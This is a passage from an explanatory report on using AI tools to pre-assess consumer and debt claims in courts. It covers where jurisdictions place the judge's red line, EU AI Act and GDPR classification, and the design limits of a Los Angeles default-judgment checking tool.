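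Human reading isn't reliable either. A reviewer with four minutes for 55 pages may well miss a clause on page 31. A tool that extracted every clause on interest, penalties and jurisdiction from the contract could help judges meet their duty, provided it showed the clauses themselves and the court wrote the list of what to look for. If the tool reports "no unfair terms found", the judge should see which terms it checked.

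In mass claims, a judge could read each version of a bank's standard contract in full once, and the tool could then report where an individual contract differs. The judge would still have to consider the circumstances in which each borrower signed, as the directive requires. In *Lintner* (2020), however, the Court of Justice limited the duty to examine terms to those connected with the subject of the dispute, so a judge need not review a whole mortgage contract because of one contested fee.

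### Where courts and ministries draw the line

The German presidents' paper, which fifty-five people from all the higher court districts worked on, is the most detailed attempt so far to define what must stay with the judge. It treats tasks such as recording metadata as safe because they don't involve judicial power. Anything that prepares a decision falls into what the paper calls a grey zone, where acceptability depends on the kind of software. Software that follows fixed rules is probably unproblematic, since people can trace how it got from the facts to the result, though it can't recognise a case that departs from the norm. Systems that learn from data are harder to justify because even experts may be unable to reconstruct how they produced their output.

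The presidents draw a "red line" where the software stops assisting and starts to prejudge. They say the judge must weigh evidence, apply legal rules to facts, exercise discretion, balance interests, and make any predictions with direct legal consequences. They also want caution with proposed decisions, because even a judge who formally decides may start from the machine's answer and think less broadly.

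Taken literally, that would rule out much of pre-assessment, including a requirement check as simple as the three-hour threshold. Yet the same paper is more permissive about mass claims. Where judges already work with model judgments and text blocks, it suggests that AI could generate the blocks or even whole proposed decisions, and might avoid mistakes in adapting a template to the case. It names FraUKe as an example and describes a tool that analyses both sides' pleadings, checks the key facts and produces an automated draft judgment, which differs noticeably from Brandenburg's description.

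One way to reconcile the two passages is to let the tool propose an answer as long as the judge applies the law afresh. The paper suggests ways to encourage this, such as having the tool generate arguments against its own proposal. It also describes a stricter design, in which judges sketch their reasoning and the software only writes it out or points out contradictions. This design fits the presidents' own argument better, because if a finished proposal can narrow a judge's thinking, labelling it a "proposal" won't do much to prevent that.

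In May 2026, the presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte (higher regional courts) adopted the *Grundlagenpapier 2026 zum Einsatz von KI und algorithmischen Systemen in der Justiz* (2026), together with seven recommendations. One is that AI should support preparation but not replace judicial decisions. The paper and its recommendations are policy rather than law, and an independent judge needn't follow them.

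The Dutch judiciary has set a simpler limit by keeping its AI assistant out of the "primary process", the work of deciding cases. RechtspraakGPT, released on 10 December 2025, structures, summarises and rewrites text. It runs on GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model, and has no access to the web. The Council for the Judiciary forbids judges and court clerks to use commercial tools such as ChatGPT. Under this limit, a judge may have the assistant shorten a policy memo but presumably not a statement of claim, although the software does the same thing in both cases. The rule is easy to explain, but it gives up any help a tool could offer with large numbers of flight claims.

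Van den Hurk and Klaar are more specific about criminal cases. They would never let a language model identify the issues of proof, establish facts, write the reasons on the evidence or propose a sentence. Their ban on identifying the issues is striking because many designers would call that preparation. But whoever frames the questions has a large influence on the answers, in a dispute over a loan contract as much as in a criminal case.

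Colombia's Constitutional Court assessed an actual judgment in T-323 of 2024. In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena deciding a case about the costs of an autistic child's treatment had put legal questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in his judgment. The Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before using the chatbot. It also held that AI can't replace a judge's own reasoning, that judges must disclose and verify their use of it, and that the judiciary's governing council should issue guidance. As in the South African arbitration, the order of events was decisive, so the ruling offers little support to a Colombian judge who consults a chatbot before deciding.

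### The case for letting a machine go first

Szanciło would go further than any of these authorities. He accepts that the Polish constitution requires a human judge, but argues that it's worth considering a pilot in which AI decides simple, repetitive cases that depend on documents, such as disputes over Swiss-franc loans, at first instance. He sets two conditions for any use of AI: it must not reduce citizens' right to a court, and it should shorten proceedings. He considers the appeal extremely important. Poland guarantees at least two instances, so a human judge could hear the appeal, although he also mentions the theoretical possibility of robots deciding cases all the way up to the Supreme Court.

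Delay is a strong argument for this proposal. Article 6 guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time as well as an independent tribunal, and a consumer who waits three years for an Indian commission has a human decision-maker only in theory. Many people would prefer an answer next week that they could reject in order to see a judge over a better answer years later. If most of them accepted the quick answer, judges would have more time for the remaining cases. Germany already does something similar with undisputed debts. Its courts issue payment orders largely by computer, without examining whether the debt exists, and the debtor can force a normal lawsuit by objecting.

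But this only works if people who get a bad decision ask for the judge. Suppose the machine approves 1,000 debt claims, of which 40 should fail, roughly the defect rate that Worledge and colleagues found in Los Angeles. If 6% of the wronged debtors object, the same rate at which defendants respond there, two or three of the 40 would get their case corrected. The Court of Justice made the same point about Spanish payment orders in 2012, when it said that consumers may fail to object because the deadline is short, the costs put them off or they don't know their rights.

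Franc loans are also an odd choice. These cases do depend on documents, but they are disputes about unfair terms, where EU law requires the most of judges. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that a judge who finds such a term unfair must explain to the borrower what would follow if the contract were void. A machine could send a standard letter, but the letter would have to explain what would happen to that particular borrower's mortgage.

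The proposal also raises a constitutional problem. If only a human may administer justice, a machine's first-instance judgment is unlawful even if the parties can appeal. A weaker version could avoid this by treating the machine's answer as a settlement offer that binds only if both sides actively accept it, since counting silence as acceptance would bring back the problem of the absent debtor. The American Arbitration Association has gone some way in this direction with an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. According to Milo, the parties check its summaries and a human arbitrator reviews and finalises its draft award. Unlike construction firms, consumers who "agree" in the small print can't negotiate over such terms, and Directive 93/13 lists some compulsory arbitration clauses among the terms that may be unfair.

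A quick offer with easy access to a judge seems worth testing when passengers or other consumers sue. But when a business sues consumers, it would mostly speed up the collection of debts, including those they don't owe.

### When a ministry owns the tool

Szanciło notes that AI would be free of outside influences except the assumptions people put into the algorithm. That exception is large if a justice ministry chooses the assumptions, since it could, for example, decide which requirements a tool checks, which judgments it retrieves and which text appears first. In a 2019 ruling on Poland's Supreme Court, the Court of Justice made clear that judicial independence rules out indirect influence on judges' decisions as well as direct instructions.

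Even the parts of a tool that look harmless raise the question of what must stay with the judge. A missing or slanted summary in the case-law database of Poland's franc assistant wouldn't bind a judge, but a busy judge might never open the full text.

The German paper would allow the administration or outside companies to program a tool and select its data if the judiciary has effective control. It would bar the administration from requiring judges to use software that supports their decisions, or steering them towards particular results. The paper also objects to indirect pressure through efficiency targets, staffing formulas or performance reviews that assume the use of AI, and to making judges justify ignoring a tool.

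Staffing formulas may be the most realistic danger. Suppose a ministry believes a tool saves ten minutes per flight claim and allots judges ten minutes less for each one. Judges can still read the whole file, but those who do will fall behind. This is presumably one reason the presidents insist that AI must not be used to cut staff.

Consistency checks also need care. The paper mentions tools that could compare a draft with the case-law of the highest courts. A warning that the draft departs from a supreme court ruling is useful, but blocking the judgment until the conflict is removed would be hard to defend. In *Hann-Invest* (2024), the Court of Justice rejected a Croatian practice in which a judge from outside the panel could hold back a finished judgment because it didn't fit the court's case-law. Software that did the same on a ministry's behalf would be even harder to defend.

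A court that takes over a ministry's tool should therefore ask for a committee of judges that approves the checks, the standard texts and every later change to them. It also needs a way to switch the tool off. Counting how often judges reject a recommendation helps with testing, but the ministry should get only totals, because a list naming the judges would soon look like a performance review.

### Tasks in a consumer case

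The table applies these limits to the usual tasks. It mostly follows the German presidents and adds own-motion review from EU law. No country's law contains exactly this division, and the Dutch rule would exclude most of the middle group.

| Task | Who may do it | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Register the claim and copy names and addresses | court may delegate | mistakes are easy to see and correct |
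| Calculate distances, deadlines and interest | court may delegate | fixed rules, and the judge settles which facts go in |
| Group suits over the same flight | court may delegate | the group must not carry a standard result with it |
| Extract times, sums and payments | tool may propose | each entry links to its page, and the judge makes the finding |
| List disputed and undisputed facts | tool may propose | the list already depends on a first legal view of the case |
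| Find similar judgments | tool may propose | the judge can search beyond the results |
| Point out possibly unfair terms | tool may propose | the judge still examines the relevant terms that the tool didn't flag |
| Check a fixed threshold, such as three hours | tool may propose | the judge confirms the facts and the meaning of "arrival" |
| Draft reasons after the judge has chosen the result | tool may propose | the judge can change every part |
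| Recommend a result before the judge has a view | tool may propose, but this is the most contested case | the judge must apply the law afresh |
| Weigh conflicting evidence | judge only | part of the binding finding of facts |
| Decide whether a storm was extraordinary or a term unfair | judge only | requires a judgment about the individual case |
| Exercise discretion and give the judgment | judge only | the core of judicial power |
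| Approve the tool's legal checks and standard texts | judges, not the ministry or vendor | protects independence |

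## Meeting the rules on high-risk systems and automated decisions

Once a court has decided what to leave to its judges, it must find out which laws apply to the tool. In the EU the two main ones are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Short of a ban, the AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Most AI tools that do more than sort consumer cases will probably be high-risk, and the duties for them start on 2 December 2027. The GDPR already applies and restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

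### Does the tool fall into the category for courts?

The AI Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output, which excludes programs that merely carry out rules written by people. The Act therefore probably does not cover Cologne's text search for flight claims or the loan calculator in Poland's assistant.

For other tools, the relevant category is point 8(a) of the Act's Annex III, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces. It covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts of a case, as well as similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, adds that AI may support judges but final decision-making must remain a human activity. It also excludes from this category purely administrative work that doesn't affect individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.

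The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this category to courts in some detail. The consultation on them ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which still described them as a draft in September. Even a final version won't be binding. The introductory part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

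Point 8(a) joins interpreting and applying with "and", so read literally it covers only tools that help both to interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts. The European Commission treats the two as alternatives, so help with either is enough. A vendor could object that this stretches the wording, but the objection would make little difference for most pre-assessment tools, because a tool that applies a rule to a file has nearly always interpreted the file first.

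Point 8(a) covers only tools used on the court's side, not the software of a claims portal or an airline's lawyers. It may also cover AI that a court-appointed expert uses to analyse the file. Tools used by arbitrators and ombudsmen are covered if the procedure has legal effects, even if the result binds only the trader, but not if passenger and airline may both refuse the ombudsman's proposal. Separate EU rules on consumer dispute resolution, amended in 2025, entitle the parties to know about automated decision-making and to ask for a human review, even if the software isn't AI.

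Having a judge review every output doesn't change a tool's risk classification. In the Commission's view, the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also exempt a system from the category. Van den Hurk and Klaar, the Dutch appeal judge and legal adviser, similarly told their audience that the kind of use determines the risk class. A vendor who calls a tool low-risk because "the judge always decides" is therefore mistaken.

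### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system in the category can still escape the high-risk label under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing the style of a finished judgment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
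- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider, usually the developer, decides whether a system meets a condition for exemption. It must still register an exempt system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to supply, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

No exception applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or economic situation. While extracting a flight number isn't profiling, predicting which debtors are unlikely to respond would be, even if the court only wanted the prediction to plan its workload.

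The Commission considers influence as well as timing when deciding whether a task is "preparatory". Pre-assessment therefore does not qualify for this exemption from the high-risk rules merely because it happens before the judge has formed a view. Indexing or linking documents is preparatory, as is giving an official general information, such as references to the relevant legal provisions. A specific recommendation or evaluation of the case is not, because it plays a decisive role in what follows.

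Arguably, this leaves too little of the exception. The exception covers tasks that prepare an assessment, and a task with no effect on the assessment would hardly prepare it. The Commission replies that exceptions to rules protecting fundamental rights should be read narrowly, and that Article 6(3) requires that a system not materially influence the outcome. That seems right for recommendations, but it is harder to apply to extracted facts, which can determine the outcome of a flight claim even if the system recommends nothing.

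A developer also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a tool into harmless modules. The Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that extracts and groups facts, finds similar decisions, and suggests text for the judgment based on earlier outcomes. Extracting and grouping facts could be exempt on its own, but the three functions together are high-risk. The plan for MAKI closely resembles this example because it combines data extraction with text from similar cases.

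### A sorter, a checker and a drafter

The Commission would exempt a system that only reads incoming claims and labels them as contract or inheritance cases. Grouping our passenger's suit with the forty others over the same flight is much the same task. The system loses the exemption if it also labels documents as "useful" and "less useful", or goes beyond purely technical checks to recommend whether a claim is admissible.

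OLGA is a borderline case. One argument against treating it as high-risk is that the preamble to the Act gives the classification of incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task, and Stuttgart's judges wrote the orders themselves and can change each category. But each category leads to a finished order, so OLGA groups cases by their features and supplies the matching text, as does the system for repetitive cases in the Commission's example. This similarity looks like the stronger argument, so a court should probably treat a tool like OLGA as high-risk.

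An AI system that recommends whether a single requirement is met, such as a delay of over three hours, would normally be high-risk. The Commission reads "applying the law" as covering individual elements of a case, even if the tool doesn't recommend a judgment.

However, subtracting one time from another is a small, well-defined task, and the Commission accepts that a narrow procedural task can occur during the assessment itself. It also treats checks on court fees and powers of attorney as administrative. The distinction seems to be between checking whether a file is complete and assessing its legal effect. "No assignment of the debt found in the file" reports a missing document, much like the incomplete forms that an exempt system may flag, whereas "The claimant owns the debt" answers a legal question. A checklist for default judgments that answers legal questions is hard to describe as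 clerical, however short the answers are.

If the judge enters the two times and a fixed rule subtracts one from the other, the calculation may not involve an AI system. But if a language model picks the times from the pleadings and passes them to the calculator, the court is again using a combined system.

The third tool drafts reasons. The Commission firmly classifies systems as high-risk if they analyse the submissions, identify the law and draft a judgment. It gives the same classification to systems that draft small claims decisions from structured data and legal templates, and says no exception applies to them.

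A tool like FraUKe, where the judge picks the result first, is probably high-risk if a language model has to find the reasons. Giving reasons is part of deciding. A judge who can't write convincing reasons for a result may change it, and a program that writes them fluently removes that warning. Supporters of the tool could say that the decision is already complete and the software only improves how the judge expresses it, but the Commission's own examples of improvement start from text a judge has already drafted. If the program only inserts details into text blocks under fixed rules, the better argument is that it isn't AI.

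Whether the judge decides before the draft appears matters a great deal for the constitutional question, but classification under the AI Act depends mainly on the purpose for which the provider built the tool. A court can't make a high-risk drafting system exempt by telling its judges to decide before they see the draft, though that's still good advice.

Many products contain other functions too. The draft guidelines, whose examples also appear on the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page, treat them as follows:

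| Function | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Search case-law by keyword or area of law | not high-risk |
| Select precedents by analysing the facts of the case | high-risk |
| Build a timeline from the evidence, without evaluating it | outside the category |
| Transcribe a hearing | outside the category |
| Select the key arguments from the transcript | could be high-risk |
| Assign cases by judges' specialisation and workload | outside the category |
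| Proofread a finished judgment | exempt at most |
| Compare the judge's draft with the file and point out facts it doesn't address | exempt if the tool suggests no answers |

The timeline is the least convincing entry because the Commission assumes that a tool can organise facts without drawing conclusions from them. Even recording a flight's arrival time requires choosing between when the plane touches down and when a door opens.

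The final row may interest courts that want help without the full set of duties. A tool that reads the file after the judge has written a draft could point out the penalty clause on page 31 if the draft doesn't mention it. The Commission's example covers only factual questions, so calling the clause unfair would probably go beyond it. Such a tool would save little time because the judge has already done the work.

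If it is unclear whether a planned tool is high-risk, the court should assume that it is. A careful court would want to meet many of the duties below anyway, and adding logs or a stop function later costs more than planning for them.

### What the AI Act will require, and when

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

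Court tools fall under Annex III, so the high-risk rules apply to them from 2 December 2027. The later date, 2 August 2028, is for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives both dates. By then, only one of the missing standards had appeared, on quality management for providers. A system that follows such a standard is presumed to comply, so providers can't yet rely on that presumption for most duties.

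Older tools may have more time to comply. The 2024 version of the Act set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that were already in use when the high-risk rules began. A court that hopes to use this later deadline should check the amended Article 111, and shouldn't rely on the deadline for a tool whose design keeps changing.

Under the Act, the court is normally the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, but it can also be the provider. A justice ministry that has a tool built and puts it into service under its own name takes on the provider's duties as well, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The states that share a tool therefore need to agree who the provider is before they sign the contract.

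Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it. The people responsible must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the tool can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions. If it often misreads scanned letters from airlines, the judge needs to know.
2. Remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions recommendations for human decisions as a particular concern, which describes pre-assessment well.
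3. Interpret the output correctly. A judge who sees "95%" must know whether it is a measured accuracy rate or the model's own guess.
4. Decide not to use the tool in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene or stop it safely. This matters more for a program that processes a thousand claims overnight than for one that drafts a single letter.

The article requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not stop them from accepting a wrong answer. The article also sets no minimum review time, so a court could provide every function it lists and still allow only four minutes per case.

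Article 26 helps somewhat by requiring the court, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" arguably includes enough time to open the file, although the Act doesn't specify this. The court must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, and tell the people affected about the tool. If the tool may pose a serious risk, the court must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

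Deployers already have a duty to support their staff's AI literacy, though the Omnibus weakened it. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support that literacy but needn't guarantee any particular level.

High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the deployer must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for consumer cases, because an appeal can take longer and a debtor may first learn of a default judgment when money is taken from their bank account. Subject to data protection law, a court should keep the logs at least until the ordinary ways of challenging the judgment have ended. The logs should show which version of the tool produced the recommendation and which pages it used.

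Article 27 also requires a public body to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes the procedure in which the court will use the tool, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks, the human oversight, and what happens if a risk materialises. For a debt-collection tool, the assessment shouldn't rely on the debtor's right to object as the main safeguard, since so few debtors respond.

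The court notifies the supervisory authority of the result. The Omnibus saves some paperwork by letting the court cross-reference the data protection assessment that the GDPR may already require. The EU's AI Office must also provide a template questionnaire.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An ordinary judgment already gives reasons, but those reasons needn't mention the tool. German default judgments usually contain no reasons, so the right could matter most to people who lost without taking part in the case.

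The date from which this right applies is uncertain. The version of Article 113 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the provision that makes a court tool "high-risk" is in one of the postponed sections. The more natural reading is probably that the right cannot apply to high-risk systems until that provision does, but a claimant could argue that it already applies because Annex III already lists the tools.

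### When a recommendation is already a decision

The Omnibus does not change the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A judgment for 2,000 euros has legal effects. The usual defence is that a judge signs the judgment, so the decision isn't "solely" automated.

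The Court of Justice weakened that defence on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of the method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

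The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would not have to provide it.

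The SCHUFA ruling may also apply to recommendations made to a judge. The resemblance is strongest in a default case, where software reports that every requirement is met, a hurried reviewer agrees, and the debtor owes the money. Having a human make the final decision didn't help SCHUFA, and there is no obvious reason a signature should matter more in court if the person signing hasn't looked at the file.

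But courts differ from banks in three ways. A bank is mostly free to refuse a loan for any lawful reason, whereas a judge has to apply the law to the facts. The parties can see the court file and can usually appeal. The court may also run the tool itself, so that the same institution makes the decision and has the information about how the tool works. This last difference shrinks if a ministry or a company operates the tool, because the judge may then know as little about it as the bank knew about the score.

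A third possible difference is that SCHUFA predicted a person's behaviour, while a requirement check may only establish whether a signature is present. This matters less because Article 22 covers automated processing generally, "including profiling", so a decision can fall under it without any prediction.

The Court of Justice doesn't seem to have applied *SCHUFA* to a court's own software. The judgment's reasoning probably covers a recommendation that reviewers routinely adopt, but probably not one that a judge tests against the file. The two are hard to tell apart. A high rate of agreement proves little, because if 96 of 100 claims are sound, even a careful reviewer will agree with a good tool most of the time. A better test is whether reviewers catch the four unsound claims.

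Only individuals have this right, so the passenger and the debtor can rely on it but the airline and the bank can't. A legislature can authorise fully automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. Germany's code of civil procedure, for example, expressly allows machine processing of payment orders. A ministry's press release about a pilot does not provide this legal authority. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so courts should watch for changes to the text.

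The GDPR applies to courts, but national law may restrict people's rights where this is necessary and proportionate to protect judicial independence and court proceedings. Data protection authorities can't supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. In 2022 the Court of Justice interpreted "judicial capacity" broadly, to include giving journalists temporary access to case documents.

A debtor who complains to the authority about a recommendation in a live case may therefore have to go elsewhere, perhaps to an appeal court or a supervisory body within the judiciary. A company that trains a model on old judgments isn't acting in a judicial capacity, so the authority should still be able to examine that work. The AI Act similarly forbids its market regulators to interfere with judicial activity.

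### California's policies and Brazil's risk classes

California regulates the subject much more simply. Rule 10.430 of its Rules of Court, in force since September 2025, covers only generative AI. A court that doesn't ban generative AI must adopt a policy on it. The policy must prohibit unlawful discrimination and the entry of confidential information into public AI systems, and it must require users to take reasonable steps to check the output and correct mistakes. It must also require disclosure when the final version of a work for the public consists entirely of AI output.

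The rule applies to court staff for any purpose, but to judges only for tasks outside their role in deciding cases. A separate standard, 10.80, covers that role and gives judges guidance instead of binding rules. In Los Angeles, the court's mandatory policy would therefore cover an attorney who used a language model to verify a default request, but not a judge who used the same model to decide the request.

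Rule 10.430 has no risk classes, public register or fundamental-rights assessment, and it doesn't require independent testing before a court uses a tool on live cases. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, reports that the Los Angeles court has a contract worth about $314,000 with Learned Hand, whose tool can write research memos and draft orders. The court said it was testing the tool on motions it had already decided, but the contract also allows tests on live cases. In the EU, the tool's drafting function would almost certainly make it high-risk.

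Brazil's rules are closer to the EU's. Resolution 615 of 2025, from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, sorts court AI into high-risk and low-risk uses. It also prohibits some systems, including those that don't allow a human to review their results. High-risk systems need an assessment of their effects and continued monitoring.

The three tools do not all fall into the same risk category there. Sorting and grouping cases is low-risk, as it mostly is in the EU. Drawing conclusions about how a legal rule applies to specific facts is high-risk, and this would probably include recommending that a flight delay qualifies for compensation. Producing text to help with a judgment is low-risk if the judge supervises the work, gives the instructions (especially on the merits), and decides the final version.

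A tool like FraUKe could therefore be low-risk in Brazil and, if it used a language model, high-risk in the EU. The Brazilian rule gives weight to whether the judge decides before the software writes, but it is easier to evade, because a judge who types "grant the claim" after a glance at the file has technically given an instruction. As a partial check, the resolution requires the court's internal system to record the use of generative AI automatically for monitoring and possible audits, though judges may choose whether to mention it in the decision.

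## Building an assessment that the reader can check

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk tools to let people understand and override the output, but it doesn't specify how. Two research teams have described their designs in enough detail for a court to learn from them. Worledge and colleagues built the Default Assistant with judges and attorneys from the Los Angeles court, for debt buyers' requests for default judgment. It answers narrow legal questions and shows the passage behind each answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built Nyay-Darpan for India's consumer commissions. It summarises the file and looks for similar judgments, but anyone who wants to check a summary has to go back to the file.

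### From the Civil Code to seven requirements

The Los Angeles team started from Section 1788.58 of California's Civil Code (reproduced on the legal website FindLaw), which lists nine things that a debt buyer must state in the complaint. They include the balance at charge-off (the point at which the original lender wrote the debt off as a loss), the debtor's last known address, and the names of everyone who has bought the debt since charge-off.

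Under section 1788.60, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a court may not give judgment unless the debt buyer proves six of the nine items with business records and a sworn declaration. The debt buyer must also submit a copy of the contract or a similar document. If it asks for a default judgment without complying, the court must refuse and may dismiss the case.

Judges, court attorneys and legal academics turned these rules, plus one from general procedure, into seven requirements. The list reflects what the court checked in September 2025.

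| Requirement | What the file must contain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request matches complaint | a request for no more damages or interest than the complaint asked for, and for fees or costs only if the complaint did | general procedure |
| Agreement to the debt | the contract, or a monthly statement with a purchase, last payment or balance transfer | 1788.60(b) |
| Sworn declaration | a declaration under penalty of perjury from someone with personal knowledge of the records | 1788.60(a) |
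| Charge-off balance | the balance in the complaint, and sworn evidence for it | 1788.58(a)(4), 1788.60(a) |
| Last payment and time limit | the date in the complaint, sworn evidence for it, and a lawsuit within four years of a proven date | 1788.58(a)(5), 1788.60(a) |
| Debtor's address | the name and last known address in the complaint, and sworn evidence for the address | 1788.58(a)(7), 1788.60(a) |
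| Chain of title | every buyer of the debt after charge-off, and sworn evidence for the chain | 1788.58(a)(8), 1788.60(a) |

The team splits each requirement into yes-or-no questions, which it calls sub-requirements. For the address, one question is whether the complaint gives it and another is whether sworn evidence supports it. The team's human reviewers answered 8,400 such questions, or about 14 per case if three people reviewed each of the 200 cases first collected.

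The sub-requirements are joined by "and", so a case that fails one of them fails the whole requirement. This makes the tool err towards raising an alarm. Suppose a requirement has three sub-requirements, and the tool judges each one correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others. It will correctly pass about 91% of sound files and raise a false alarm on the other 9%. If a file has one defect, the tool raises no alarm only if it misses the defect and passes the other two sub-requirements, which happens less than 3% of the time.

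Accepting some false alarms to avoid missing defects seems right when the debtor isn't there to object. A false alarm takes a reviewer a minute or two, while a missed defect may cost the debtor part of their wages. But if false alarms become frequent, reviewers will start to dismiss them without checking them.

The seven requirements don't cover the whole statute, at least not under separate headings. Section 1788.58 also requires the debt buyer to state that it is the sole owner of the debt (or may act for all the owners) and to explain any interest and fees added after charge-off. If the complaint already includes interest that the debtor doesn't owe, checking the first requirement in the table won't reveal it, just as the penalty interest on page 31 went unnoticed in the earlier example because the addition was correct.

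A checklist of this kind can't catch problems when the evidence isn't in the file. California Courts' *Defenses you can use in a debt lawsuit*, a guide for people sued by a creditor, includes identity theft, bankruptcy and payments that the creditor never credited, which usually only the debtor can point out. Seven correct "Satisfied" answers therefore mean that the debt buyer's papers are in order, not that the debtor owes the money. A court could usefully state this on the reviewer's screen.

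### From a scanned page to a cited answer

The Default Assistant receives a case as PDF files: the complaint, the request for default judgment, and often one or more declarations with business records attached. Some contain searchable text and others are only images of paper. The software then works through these steps:

1. **Text recognition.** A Microsoft service turns the pages into text and preserves tables and headings. The team chose it after testing several options and inspecting ten representative cases by hand.
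2. **Splitting by page.** The software cuts the text where the original pages end, which keeps a table together with its heading.
3. **Indexing.** An OpenAI model converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Pages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
4. **Retrieval.** For each sub-requirement, the software runs a search query that the team wrote in advance. It returns the 4 or 10 closest pages, depending on the requirement.
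5. **Extraction.** The language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotes and tables it needs to answer the question. Its instructions include a few worked examples.
6. **Locating the quotes.** Ordinary software searches for each quote in the original document, allowing for small differences in wording and spacing. It finds tables by their values.
7. **Discarding.** If the software finds the passage, it replaces the model's version with the exact words from the file. If it can't, it throws the quote away.
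8. **Answering.** The language model receives only the surviving passages. It answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and adds a short explanation with citations.

Unusually, the evidence comes before the answer. Many systems write an answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and then look for sources. Either way, the model can produce a conclusion and attach sources that only appear to support it. Worledge and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, including one by Slobodkin and colleagues in 2024, in which finding the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims.

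They also had a reason to prefer quotes to a longer explanation of the model's reasoning. In several earlier studies they cite, free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A reviewer can compare a quote with the answer in a few seconds, although the quote doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

The screen shows the reviewer the recommendation, the explanation and the quote. In one example, the tool reports a last payment on 4 December 2022 and quotes the supporting sentence from page 2 of the complaint. A link opens the original page, with the passage highlighted where possible. The reviewer then selects "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for that sub-requirement, and must do so even when accepting the tool's recommendation.

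The screen also marks two background details in the sidebar, the charge-off creditor and the account number, as "Identified with AI". Everything else in the sidebar comes from the court's case management system. The label is useful because later checks can reuse the general case information that the tool gathers first, so a wrong account number might cause errors in several answers. A reviewer would do well to confirm those two details before anything else.

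### What the quote check misses

Step 6 catches sentences that the language model invents. This is useful because invented text is the mistake a hurried reader is least likely to suspect. The check doesn't show that the tool found the right pages, or that it read and interpreted them correctly.

The first step is retrieval. Files average 55 pages, so 4 pages are about 7% of a file and 10 pages about 18%. The team reports that the search rarely missed relevant pages in its development set, but that set contained only 20 cases. The search could miss more pages when a debt buyer arranges its exhibits differently.

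Text recognition can go wrong without warning. If the software reads "2021" on a faint scan as "2024", the model will copy "2024", and an automated check will probably find a match for the quote, because a program can search only the recognised text of a scanned page. To catch the error, someone has to open the link to the original page.

A genuine quote can also fail to prove the point it is cited for. For example, the words "I have reviewed the account records" in a declaration don't show that the person who signed it has personal knowledge of how the company keeps those records. Another common problem is an authentic account statement that belongs to a different account.

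When the software discards quotes, the resulting errors are more likely to go unnoticed if they favor the debt buyer. If it discards a passage that helps the debt buyer, the tool will probably answer "Not Satisfied" and a person will look into it. If it discards a passage that hurts the debt buyer, such as a statement with a lower balance, the remaining evidence may look fine and nobody gets a warning. To address this, the tool could show the reviewer the discarded passages or run a separate search for evidence that contradicts the complaint.

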